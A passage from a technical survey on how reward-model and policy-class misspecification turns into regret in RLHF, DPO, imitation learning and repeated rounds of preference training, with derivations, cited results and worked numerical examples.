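The contrast between the methods also disappears when the reward model and the policy use the same features, the reference policy is uniform and no parameter constraint is binding. The reward and policy classes then match, so RLHF and DPO return the same policy by the argument above. If one method's bound has a constant error and the other's has a vanishing error, that difference must be in the bounds, since the methods' actual errors are the same. Even where a smaller $\beta$ reduces the extra term, it raises the statistical error in Nika and colleagues' DPO bound, which is of order $d_P/(\beta n)$ for $d_P$ policy features and $n$ comparisons. Cutting $\beta$ to a tenth therefore requires ten times as many comparisons to keep the statistical error the same.

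## How model error becomes loss for the trained policy

How much true reward a policy loses depends on where the misspecified model's errors are, so a developer can't work out the loss just from knowing what the model converges to. The location of the errors matters because training moves the policy towards the responses that the model scores highest, and those may be rare in the data.

### From reward error to regret

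Let $e = \hat r - r^*$ be the error of the fitted reward, and let $J$ be the average true reward minus the KL penalty, as before. The *regret* of the trained policy $\hat\pi$ is $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$. Using $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$ adds $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]$ to the objective of each policy $\pi$. Since $\hat\pi$ has the highest value of this altered objective,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e].$$

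The regret is at most the amount by which the reward model overrates the trained policy relative to the ideal one.

Now let $\mu$ be the distribution of responses in the training data, and $\varepsilon$ the root-mean-square of $e$ under $\mu$. Suppose that neither policy produces any response more than $C$ times as often as $\mu$ does. Then for either policy,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^2]} \;\le\; \sqrt{C\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]} = \sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon,
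\qquad\text{so}\qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon.$$

An offset that depends only on the prompt changes both averages equally, so $\varepsilon$ can be computed with whichever offset makes it smallest. If the policy class excludes $\pi^*$, the same argument applies to the best policy in the class, $\bar\pi$, and the regret gains the term $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ from the previous section.

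If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the error is 0.1, the bound is 0.4 for $C=4$ and 2 for $C=100$. The second bound is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1 without a KL penalty or 2 with one. Bounding the two averages together would replace the factor $2\sqrt C$ with $\sqrt{2C}$, lowering the bounds to 0.28 and 1.41 (own derivation).

More data reduces only part of $\varepsilon$. Suppose the best reward in the class is off by 0.08 and the error from finite data adds at most another 0.02. At $C=4$, the bound is 0.40. Four times as many comparisons would roughly halve the error from finite data and lower the bound to about 0.36, but no amount of data would bring it below 0.32 (own arithmetic).

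Errors of this size barely change the log loss. For a pair with true reward gap $a$ and fitted gap $b$, the extra loss is exactly $\tfrac12\sigma'(\xi)(a-b)^2$ for some $\xi$ between $a$ and $b$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from $\mu$, an error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ adds only 0.0020 to 0.0025 nats per comparison to an entropy of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 nats, whose exact value is unknown (own derivation).

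### A small average error in the wrong place

Consider a hundred equally common responses. Ninety-nine are worth 0.9 and the reward model scores them correctly. The last is worth 0, but the model gives it 1. The root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{0.01\times 1^2} = 0.1$. A policy trained without a KL penalty always produces the worthless response, so its regret is 0.9. (The example is invented, and its figures are own arithmetic.)

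Liu and colleagues describe the KL penalty as protection against policies that exploit such weaknesses in the reward model. Here it works well at $\beta = 0.1$, where the trained policy gives the worthless response 2.7% of the time, but at $\beta = 0.02$ the policy gives that response 60% of the time.

When fitted rewards lie between 0 and 1, the closed form for the optimal policy implies that its probability for any response is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times the reference policy's. If the comparisons come from the reference policy, $e^{1/\beta}$ is a valid $C$ for unrestricted policies, but it grows quickly as $\beta$ shrinks, from 2.7 at $\beta=1$ to about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.1 gives a loss bound of 30 (own arithmetic).

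A small measured KL divergence does not ensure a small $C$ either, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data*. Suppose the trained policy produces a response 10% of the time and the reference policy produces it once in 220,000 draws. The ratio of these probabilities is 22,000, but if the policies otherwise agree, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is only 0.9 nats (own arithmetic).

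Trained language models are far outside the range where the bound is useful. Song and colleagues trained two small models with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, and measured KL divergences of 45 and 69 nats from the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average log ratio, and the largest log ratio must be at least that big, so $C$ is at least $e^{45}$, or about $3\times10^{19}$. For the bound to fall below 1, the reward error would have to be less than a billionth of a point (own arithmetic).

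The bound covers the worst case, in which the reward error falls on exactly the responses the policy comes to produce, so it doesn't show that the models were bad. A network uses the same parameters for different responses, so its errors on new responses are related to its errors on the training responses. A useful guarantee has to exploit that relation, which misspecification weakens.

### A response that the comparisons never contain

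DPO also satisfies the bound, since its policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. But nothing in its loss controls $C$. Song and colleagues show the consequence with three responses, of which the reference policy produces only the first two. Consider a policy $\pi$ whose implicit reward is too low by 0.1 on both:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)} = r^*(y_i) - 0.1 \qquad (i = 1,2),$$

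where the offset of $r^*$ makes the ideal policy exactly $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r^*/\beta}$. The reward error on the reference policy's responses is 0.1. The first two responses now have a total probability of $e^{-0.1/\beta}$ instead of 1, and the rest goes to the third. At $\beta=0.1$ the policy produces the third response 63% of the time (own arithmetic). Because the reference policy never produces it, the KL penalty is infinite and $J=-\infty$.

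The shift is the same for both covered responses, so the policy predicts every comparison between them perfectly. Its DPO loss is as low as the ideal policy's, so realizability does not rule it out, just as it did not rule out the wrong reward in the earlier squared-length example. Song and colleagues prove that such a policy exists whenever some policy gives responses that the reference policy does not cover.

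The penalty is infinite only if the reference probability is exactly zero, and a language model does not assign a probability of zero. If the model gave the third response a probability of $10^{-12}$, the policy above would incur a penalty of about 1.7 points and also lose whatever true reward the third response lacks. In two-stage RLHF with fitted rewards between 0 and 1 and the same $\beta$, training could raise the third response's probability from $10^{-12}$ to at most $2\times10^{-8}$ (own arithmetic).

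That difference explains the separation between DPO and RLHF that Song and colleagues prove. DPO needs the reference policy to cover all policies, while RLHF with fitted rewards of size at most $R'$ needs it to cover only those within a KL divergence of $2R'/\beta$ from it, because the policy RLHF trains always stays within that limit. RLHF's advantage can be slight in practice, since the limit is 20 nats at $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. Their bounds contain $C$ where the derivation above has $\sqrt C$, because they transfer the error for both responses of a pair at once.

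Their remedy, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it from unlabelled responses sampled from the current policy. On the summarisation task, it cut the larger model's divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 50.5%. Pessimistic methods, which penalise poorly covered responses, only need coverage of the ideal policy. Collecting fresh comparisons changes $\mu$, and therefore $C$, each round. Later sections discuss pessimistic methods and fresh comparisons.

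### Amplification by dimension

When a reward is linear in $d$ features, the rewards of a few well-chosen responses determine the rewards of all the others, however many there are. If the reward is only approximately linear, a linear fit can magnify the approximation error.

For example, suppose the model predicts reward as $\theta\times\text{length}$ and the data contain only answers of length 1. If the true reward of these answers is 0.1 above the best overall line, the fitted $\theta$ is 0.1 higher than that line's slope, and the prediction for an answer of length 10 is 1 above the line. If the developer had queried only the longest answer instead, an error of 0.1 on that answer would have shifted each prediction by at most 0.1.

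*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows that good but imperfect features can be nearly useless. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives a simpler version of the argument. A learner faces $k$ responses with known feature vectors, and a single linear function of these features is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward at every response. The learner picks responses one at a time, sees their exact rewards, and must name a response whose reward is within $\delta$ of the best.

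The hard case uses $k$ nearly perpendicular unit feature vectors, with inner products between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. One response has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. If we take the best response's feature vector as the weights, the linear prediction is 1 for that response and within $\varepsilon$ of 0 for the rest. This works whichever response is best, so the features don't reveal which one it is. Each query that returns 0 rules out one candidate, and the learner needs $(k+1)/2$ queries on average.

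High-dimensional space has room for a huge number of such vectors, about $e^{d\varepsilon^2/8}$. At $d = 8{,}192$, which Liu and colleagues list as the feature dimension of LLaMA 70B, an error of 0.2 allows $6\times10^{17}$ of them (own arithmetic). More generally, for some feature sets the learner needs at least

$$\frac12\exp\left(\frac{d-1}{8}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\Big)^2\right)$$

queries. The number is exponential in $d$ if $\delta$ has to be a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$, and becomes manageable only when $\delta$ is around $\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

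Lattimore and colleagues also prove that this much is always achievable. For any feature set, $4d\log\log d + 16$ queries are enough to find a response within any $\delta$ above $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of the best. The learner fits least squares to a weighted set of queries. If $\rho$ gives the weights and $G = \sum_a \rho(a)\,aa^\top$, errors of at most $\varepsilon$ in the rewards move the prediction for a response with features $b$ by at most

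$$\varepsilon\sqrt{b^\top G^{-1} b}.$$

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the smallest possible maximum of $b^\top G^{-1}b$, over all choices of weights, is $d$. The learner uses a nearly optimal set that needs fewer queries, which raises the bound from $d$ to $2d$. If a developer collects data for other reasons, the error can grow by more than a factor of $\sqrt d$. In the length example, $d$ is 1 but $b^\top G^{-1}b$ is 100, so the error grew tenfold.

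At $d=8{,}192$, the method takes about 72,000 queries and guarantees a loss of at most about $258\varepsilon$. An error of 0.001 at every response could thus lead to a loss of up to 0.26 points. By the lower bound, no learner with the same number of queries can guarantee a loss below about $9\varepsilon$ on every feature set, so the method's true worst case across feature sets lies somewhere in the wide range between these two bounds (own arithmetic).

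These results assume fixed features, an error limit that holds at every response, and a learner that chooses its queries and observes rewards directly instead of comparisons. The lower bound is a worst case over feature sets, although random directions in a high-dimensional space produce such a case with non-negligible probability. In the hard case, the learner misses one excellent response, which differs from reward hacking, where it chooses an overrated one.

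Ordinary test error does not multiply $\varepsilon$ by $\sqrt d$. Lattimore and colleagues note that when test and training responses come from the same distribution, the average squared error is of order $d/n + \varepsilon^2$, where $d$ affects only the term that shrinks with more data. A reward model can therefore do well on held-out data and still be wrong by much more than $\varepsilon$ on the highest-scoring response. In tasks with many steps and a discount factor $\gamma$, the loss in their guarantee is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ now bounds the error in the long-run value of actions.

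### Amplification by sequence length

Before preference training, developers usually train a language model to reproduce example sequences by log loss on each token. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask what this achieves when no model in the class matches the source of the sequences. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole sequences,

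$$D^2(P,Q) = \sum_s\big(\sqrt{P(s)}-\sqrt{Q(s)}\big)^2,$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap. If a score between 0 and 1 measures the quality of a sequence, the model's average quality is at most $D$ below the source's. When the class contains the source, $D^2$ falls as $1/n$ for $n$ training sequences, and their length $H$ does not enter the bound.

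Without realizability, log loss can choose a much worse model than the best one available. Suppose that 99% of documents end with a question whose answer is always yes, and the other 1% repeat a single token. The class has two models. Model A reproduces the ordinary documents perfectly but gives each token of a repetitive document only a 50% chance. Model B is perfect on the repetitive documents but answers yes only 1% of the time. (The example and its figures are own arithmetic.)

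| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra log loss per document, 100 tokens | 0.69 nats | 4.56 nats |
| Extra log loss per document, 1,000 tokens | 6.93 nats | 4.56 nats |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the source | 0.02 | 1.78 |

Once the rare, repetitive documents are longer than about 660 tokens, minimizing log loss selects Model B, which answers almost every question wrong. Each extra token in one of these documents adds to Model A's loss, although Model A was already failing on that document and Model A's overall quality hardly changes.

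Rohatgi and colleagues measure the damage by the *approximation factor*, the number that multiplies the best member's $D^2$ in the guarantee.

| Training method | Approximation factor | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Up to order $H\log W/\delta$, and at least order $H$ in some cases | True token probabilities are at most $W$ times the model's; $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails |
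| Log loss on several parts of the data, then a choice among the results | Order $H\log W$ | The same limit $W$ |
| Any loss that adds up over tokens | At least order $H$ in the worst case | Separate parameters for each position, even with unlimited data |
| $\rho$-estimator | A constant | Too slow to compute for general classes |

If a model can give zero probability to something the source produces, the factor for log loss can be infinite. The $\rho$-estimator avoids both problems by comparing every model with every rival on whole sequences, using a score with an upper limit instead of the log ratio. This prevents a few documents that a model predicts terribly from outweighing all the others. So the training data contain enough information to avoid amplification, and the difficulty is computational.

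That difficulty seems to be fundamental. Rohatgi and colleagues study models whose next-token probabilities are a softmax of fixed linear features. They assume that no fast algorithm can detect a hidden parity rule in noisy data, which is a standard assumption in cryptography, and show that no polynomial-time algorithm can then achieve a factor that grows more slowly than every power of the length $H$. This result does not rule out a factor such as $\sqrt H$, and it does not cover distillation, where the learner can see the source's probabilities. With a two-token vocabulary, they can reduce the factor to order $H/K$ by learning blocks of $K$ tokens, but the running time rises steeply with $K$.

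The lower bound for losses that add up over tokens is weaker than it looks. In its hard case, the best member has $D^2 = 2^{-H}$, so the error is negligible even after multiplying by $H$. Rohatgi and colleagues say that a stronger construction is an open problem, but for log loss itself they give cases where the error is large.

They also doubt whether their measure of misspecification is meaningful for language-model pre-training. An approximation factor is useful only if some model in the class is close to the source over whole sequences. If the best model has a squared distance of 0.01 at every token, independently of the others, its squared distance over 1,000 tokens is $2(1-0.995^{1000}) \approx 1.99$, almost the maximum (own arithmetic). Even a factor of 1 would then guarantee almost nothing, though the model might write good text. They ask for other notions of misspecification that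 would allow guarantees in such cases.

In *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) reply that the growth with sequence length $H$ is an artefact of the Hellinger distance. They measure error by $\mathrm{KL}(\text{source}\,\|\,\text{model})$ over whole sequences, which equals the sum of the expected divergences at each token. If log probability ratios are bounded above, the approximation factor for log loss does not depend on $H$. The statistical term still does, and they prove that this dependence is unavoidable, but more data can offset it.

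This changes which model counts as best, but training still selects the same model. In the 1,000-token example, Model B has the lower KL divergence but still answers nearly every question wrongly. The quality guarantee that follows from their bound is the square root of half the KL divergence, so it is informative only when the divergence over the whole sequence is below 2 nats, or an average of 0.002 nats per token for 1,000 tokens (own arithmetic). If even the best model in a class diverges from the source by a fixed amount per token, its total divergence exceeds 2 nats once sequences are long enough.

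### Imitating an expert that the learner cannot match

Unlike a text generator, a robot or a software agent acts in an environment that responds at each step, so one mistake may put it in a situation that the expert's demonstrations never contained. If it errs with probability $p$ at each of $H$ steps and never recovers, it loses on average about $pH^2/2$ steps of good behaviour, which is 5 steps when $p=0.001$ and $H=100$ (own arithmetic).

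In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), the expert is outside the policy class. The learner must then make some mistakes, and demonstrations alone don't show which ones are costly. If the learner knows how its actions change the situation, a tournament between policies gives

$$V^{\text{expert}} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\|d^\pi - d^{\text{expert}}\|_1 + \text{statistical error},$$

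where $V$ is total discounted reward, with at most 1 point per step, and $d^\pi$ is the distribution of situations and actions under $\pi$. This is an agnostic guarantee, but the tournament is not a practical algorithm for large classes. A faster method lets the learner practise from situations in the expert's demonstrations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that it avoids quadratic growth of the error under a condition on the policy class that does not require the expert to be a member.

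Training a policy only from situations the expert visited can waste effort. For example, a humanoid robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point even though no policy in its class can reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that the starting situations should also cover those the best policy in the class would visit. In their experiments on continuous control and locomotion, results improved when they added other data with better coverage of these situations.

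*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, with continuous actions, a policy's error in execution can be exponentially larger in the horizon $H$ than its error on the expert's situations, even in smooth and stable systems. With discrete tokens, the growth is at most polynomial. Plain imitation also avoids exponential growth in continuous systems if the expert's data are varied enough.

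Another way to limit the damage is to let the learner stop. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) measures misspecification by the probability that the best policy in the class ever departs from the expert during a run, in either the training environment or a new one. It reports that its method "degrades gracefully" as this probability rises. The measure has the same weakness as the Hellinger distance over long sequences. A policy that departs from the expert at one step in a thousand will do so at least once in 63% of 1,000-step runs (own arithmetic), and the measure counts all of these runs whether or not the departures matter.

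## What repeated rounds of training do to the error

When developers train in rounds, as in on-policy DPO, each policy determines which pairs the next fit sees. If both responses in a pair come from the current policy, round $t$ of DPO with unlimited data computes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{y,y'} \pi_{\theta_t}(y)\,\pi_{\theta_t}(y')\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(\omega(y\succ y')\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y)-\hat r_\theta(y')\big)\Big),$$

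where $\omega$ is the true win rate and $\hat r_\theta$ the implicit reward. This is the same projection as before, except that its weights now depend on $\theta_t$.

If some policy in the class reproduces every win rate, it minimises this sum whatever the weights are. With full coverage, training finds it in the first round, and later rounds only reduce statistical error. If no policy reproduces every win rate, the minimiser can change from round to round. If the sequence of policies converges, its limit must be a *fixed point*, a policy that best fits the comparisons it generates. There may be more than one fixed point, and the sequence may not converge to any of them.

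### The three-response example over several rounds

In the example of Gopalan and colleagues, the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and the policy class is $\pi_\theta \propto (e^\theta, e^{-\theta}, 1)$. One round on unbalanced data made the best response the least likely. Now let every later round use fresh pairs from the current policy, while the reference policy stays uniform. The first–second, first–third and second–third pairs then occur in the ratio $1 : e^\theta : e^{-\theta}$, so the next parameter $\theta'$ solves

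$$2\big[\sigma(2\beta\theta')-\sigma(-1)\big] + e^{\theta}\big[\sigma(\beta\theta')-\sigma(1)\big] + e^{-\theta}\big[\sigma(\beta\theta')-\sigma(-2)\big] = 0.$$

The table gives $\theta$ after each round, with the expected true reward in brackets. (All figures for this example are own arithmetic.)

| Penalty and start | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$, uniform | 0 (1.00) | −0.43 (1.17) | −0.63 (1.26) | −0.74 (1.31) | −0.87 (1.36) |
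| $\beta=1$, reversed | 0.40 (0.90) | −0.25 (1.09) | −0.54 (1.22) | −0.69 (1.29) | −0.87 (1.36) |
| $\beta=0.1$, uniform | 0 (1.00) | −4.3 (1.97) | −19.3 (2.00) | −20.0 (2.00) | −20.0 (2.00) |
| $\beta=0.1$, reversed | 4.0 (0.98) | 8.9 (1.00) | 10.0 (1.00) | 10.0 (1.00) | 10.0 (1.00) |

At $\beta=1$, repeated rounds of training correct the reversal. The reversed policy still produces the best response 21% of the time, which is often enough for the new comparisons to correct the fit. As $\theta$ falls, the best response appears in more of the pairs, and the correction continues. Every starting value of $\theta$ leads to the same limit, and near that limit the remaining distance shrinks by a little under half each round.

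That limit falls short of the best policy in the class, which has $\theta\approx-1.0$ and an expected reward of 1.42, because DPO still fits win rates instead of rewards. The gap is small here once the KL penalty is included, with the limit scoring 1.152 and the best policy 1.154.

At $\beta=0.1$, iteration makes the reversal permanent. The reversed policy produces the best response about three times in 10,000, and the first–third pair is 55 times as common as the first–second pair. The next fit therefore matches the first–third win rate even more closely, which makes the best response rarer. From a uniform start, the same procedure reaches the best policy in the class. The two limits differ by one point of reward, and which one the procedure reaches depends only on the starting policy. The bad limit is also a local maximum of the true objective, so RLHF by small gradient steps could get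 stuck there too.

A developer could avoid this by taking some responses from another source. If half of them came from the uniform policy, the reversed start at $\beta=0.1$ would go to −2.5 after one round and settle near −6.7, with an expected reward of 2.00. These results don't prove a general rule, since changing $\beta$ alone was enough to make repeated training preserve the error instead of correcting it.

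### Cycles and collapse without a restricted class

Repeated training can fail even when the policy may be any distribution. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting for IPO, the squared-error relative of DPO, without assuming that preferences come from a reward. IPO maximises the average win rate against the sampled responses, minus the KL penalty. For some consistent rankings of ten responses, the developer's choice of sampling distribution can put the best response anywhere from first to ninth, even in one round.

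Their model of repeated training has two settings besides $\beta$ (they write $\beta$ for what is $1/\beta$ here). A share $\lambda$ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The reference policy is a geometric mixture that gives weight $\alpha$ to the current policy and $1-\alpha$ to the original reference. The next policy is then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{\,w_t(y)/\beta},$$

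where $w_t(y)$ is the win rate of $y$ against the responses sampled in round $t$.

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\tfrac12+a$, and that the original reference and the fixed source are uniform. The uniform policy is a fixed point. But a policy that produces slightly too much A makes C more successful, the next policy overproduces C, and so on round the cycle. Chen and colleagues prove that these swings never die out if

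$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

For any preferences, the policies converge to a single fixed point if

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\|P-\tfrac12\big\|_2 < 1,$$

where $P$ is the matrix of win rates and the norm is its largest singular value after subtracting one half from every entry.

For the 70% cycle from an earlier section, $a$ is 0.2. With a fixed reference ($\alpha=0$) and only fresh responses ($\lambda=1$), training oscillates if $\beta$ is below 0.115 and converges from any starting point if $\beta$ is above 0.173. At $\beta=0.1$, taking half the responses from the fixed source would guarantee convergence. If the developer replaces the reference with the current policy every round ($\alpha=1$), the oscillation persists at every $\beta$ (own arithmetic).

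Refreshing the reference also weakens the KL penalty. A fixed point of the update must satisfy

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w(y)}{\beta(1-\alpha)}\right),$$

which is the fixed point that a developer would get with an unchanging reference and a penalty of $\beta(1-\alpha)$. Setting $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$ therefore leads to the same fixed points as a fixed reference with $\beta=0.01$ (own derivation). At $\alpha=1$, nothing remains of the original penalty. Chen and colleagues prove that under strongly transitive preferences, where no two responses have the same win rates, the policy then ends up giving the top response every time. Strong transitivity means that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property, so the collapse can happen when every realizability assumption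 holds.

Chen and colleagues add that a more diverse reference cannot fundamentally prevent this concentration. That is true at $\alpha=1$. For any smaller $\alpha$, the formula above still contains the original reference at full weight, though the reference can have little effect when $\beta(1-\alpha)$ is small.

In an unrestricted class, the policy at least collapses onto the right response. But in the three-response example, if DPO's reference is replaced every round, a policy that starts with $\theta$ below about 0.97 ends up always giving the best response, and one that starts above it ends up always giving the second best. The boundary is the same for every $\beta$. The reversed policy, with $\theta=4.0$, would end up always giving the second-best response (own arithmetic).

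### Closure under the update

A proof about repeated training usually compares each new policy with an ideal next policy. Let $T(\pi)$ be the policy that the procedure would reach from $\pi$ with unlimited data and no restriction on the policy class. A class $\Pi$ is *closed under the update* if $T(\pi)$ is in $\Pi$ for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$. Closure is a condition on the successor of every policy in the class, while having the final target in the class is a condition on only one policy.

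Nan and colleagues use an update known as mirror descent. For a step size $\eta$, it is

$$T(\pi)(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\,\pi(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,e^{\,\eta P^*(y\succ\pi)},$$

where $P^*(y\succ\pi)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response from $\pi$. The Nash equilibrium $\pi^*$ is the policy for which $T(\pi^*)=\pi^*$. Consider a class whose log-probabilities are linear in some features. It contains the equilibrium if the win rates against $\pi^*$ are linear in those features, up to a constant. It is closed only if the win rates against *every* policy in the class are linear in them too (own derivation).

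The 70% cycle shows the difference. Let the reference be uniform and let the class give A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The equilibrium is the uniform policy, so the class contains both the target and the reference at $\theta=0$. From any other member, the exponential factor in the update changes the log-probabilities of the three responses by

$$0.2\,\eta\,(\pi_B-\pi_C),\qquad 0.2\,\eta\,(\pi_C-\pi_A),\qquad 0.2\,\eta\,(\pi_A-\pi_B),$$

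up to a shared constant. To stay in the class, the change for C would have to be the average of the other two, which happens only if $\pi_A=\pi_B$. The ideal successor of every policy except the target is therefore outside the class.

Training then takes the nearest available policy. For a squared-error fit on pairs from the current policy, that is

$$\theta' = (1-\eta\beta)\,\theta \;-\; 0.2\,\eta\;\frac{\cosh\theta-1}{\cosh\theta+2}.$$

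The first term pulls the policy back towards the equilibrium, and the second always pushes it towards B. At $\beta=0.01$ and with small steps, a policy that starts at $\theta=-0.25$ returns to the equilibrium. One that starts at −0.35, where it produces B 45% of the time, moves to $\theta=-20$ and then produces almost nothing but B, which loses to A 70% of the time. With an unrestricted class and the same small steps, both would converge to the equilibrium. (The example and its figures are own arithmetic.)

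Nan and colleagues call closure *mirror descent realizability*. They assume it in a relaxed form, which exempts every policy whose distance $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$ from the equilibrium is at most some small $\varepsilon_\eta$. They need the exemption because their class is finite. Exact updates approach the equilibrium without reaching it, so a class that contained all of them would be infinite. The exemption costs little if $\varepsilon_\eta$ is small enough, because any policy that close to the equilibrium has a gap (the measure of success described earlier) of at most

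$$\sqrt2\,(1+4V)\sqrt{\varepsilon_\eta},$$

where $V/\beta$ limits the log ratio between any two policies in the class. With $V=1.25$, the value in the paper's own hard case, a gap of 0.1 requires $\varepsilon_\eta$ to be about 0.00014 nats (own arithmetic). The main theorem also requires $\varepsilon_\eta$ to shrink in proportion to one over the number of rounds, so a longer run needs a class that is closed nearer to the target.

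That hard case also shows how many policies closure can require, even with one prompt and three responses. To satisfy closure, Nan and colleagues build the class from the reference policy, its successive updates and the equilibrium. At $\beta=0.01$, their formula gives about 271,000 updates (own arithmetic). A class that only had to contain the reference policy and the equilibrium would need two policies.

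*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) makes a stronger assumption for a related algorithm. It first estimates a preference function from a fixed set of comparisons, then improves the policy against that estimate over many rounds. The ideal update in each round depends on the estimate, which may be wrong, so the paper assumes that the policy class contains the ideal update for every policy in it under every preference function in a second class, which must itself contain the true one. With a thousand candidate preference functions, each policy can have up to a thousand ideal updates, all of which must be in the policy class. Nan and colleagues need only the ideal updates under the true preferences, because their algorithm estimates win rates directly in each round.

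### How errors from different rounds add up

When closure fails, every round adds an error. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the current policy to the target. Suppose the ideal update multiplies that distance by at most $\rho$, and the best available policy is at most $\varepsilon$ away from the ideal one. Then

$$d_{t+1} \le \rho\,d_t + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_t \le \rho^t d_0 + \varepsilon\,(1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{t-1}).$$

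If $\rho<1$, the sum stays below $\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$ however long training runs. An error of 0.01 per round leaves a final distance of at most 0.1 when $\rho=0.9$, and at most 1 when $\rho=0.99$. If $\rho=1$, the bound grows by $\varepsilon$ each round, and if $\rho>1$ it grows exponentially.

The cycle example reaches this limit. Each round multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta\beta$ and pushes it towards B by at most $0.2\eta$. The largest possible distance is therefore $0.2\eta/(\eta\beta)=0.2/\beta$, or 20 at $\beta=0.01$, where the policy ended up. A smaller $\eta$ would not lower the limit, because it reduces the error and the contraction in the same proportion (own derivation).

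Contraction can be very weak when the KL penalty is small. In their hard case, Nan and colleagues allow a number of rounds proportional to $1/\beta^2$, which corresponds to each update removing only a fraction of about $\beta^2$ of the remaining KL divergence. At $\beta=0.01$, an error repeated in every round could then add up to roughly 10,000 times its size in a single round (own arithmetic).

A theorem may contain such a sum and still leave misspecification out of it. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, study training that maximises one reward while keeping others, such as safety, above a threshold. Their bound on the final distance is a term that shrinks like $\rho^{t-1}$ plus

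$$\frac{2(1-\rho^t)}{1-\rho}\times(\text{error per round}).$$

They describe the second term as the effect of function approximation and finite samples. But they define the error per round as the difference between the parameter step the developer takes and the same step with exact averages, which larger batches can make as small as desired. This definition omits the error caused by a failure of closure, which is the difference between an exact parameter step and the ideal update over all distributions. They prove that these two updates coincide for tabular policies. The target in the bound is also the best policy *within the class*, so a reader would have to add the distance from that policy to the intended one.

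Li and colleagues also show why $\rho<1$ can fail even without approximation error. In a simple two-player game with payoff $x^\top A y$, simultaneous gradient steps of size $s$ multiply the distance to the solution by $\sqrt{1+s^2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is a singular value of $A$. With $s=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, the players are about 145 times as far from the solution after 1,000 rounds as when they started (own arithmetic). The average of the policies over all rounds can still converge while the last policy circles or diverges. Li and colleagues make the last policy converge by basing each step on a prediction of the next gradient.

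Developers usually deploy the last round's policy, but a theorem may cover a different one, so the reader of a proof has to check. The theorem in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* covers a uniform mixture of the policies from all rounds. Nan and colleagues' main algorithm returns either such a mixture or the policy from the round with the smallest gap.

### Self-play against example data

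Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen, Yihe Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses no human comparisons. Each round treats an example from a dataset as the preferred response and the current model's output as the rejected one, then applies a DPO-style loss with the current model as the reference. The goal is a model whose outputs have the same distribution as the data.

The earlier result about comparisons between two generators gives the ideal update. The fitted score is the log ratio of their probabilities, and here the generators are the data distribution $p$ and the current model $\pi_t$, so an unrestricted fit gives

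$$\log\pi_{t+1}(y) = \Big(1-\frac1\beta\Big)\log\pi_t(y) + \frac1\beta\log p(y) + \text{constant}.$$

The model stops changing only when $\pi_t=p$. Each round multiplies the log ratio between model and data by $1-1/\beta$. With $\beta=2$ the log ratio halves each round, and with $\beta=1$ it reaches zero after one round. With $\beta=0.1$ the factor is −9, so fully minimising the loss each round would make the model overshoot further every time (own derivation).

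If the class does not contain $p$, the fixed point changes. A model is at a fixed point if the gradient of the loss, evaluated at the model itself, is zero. There the implicit rewards are all zero, and the gradient is

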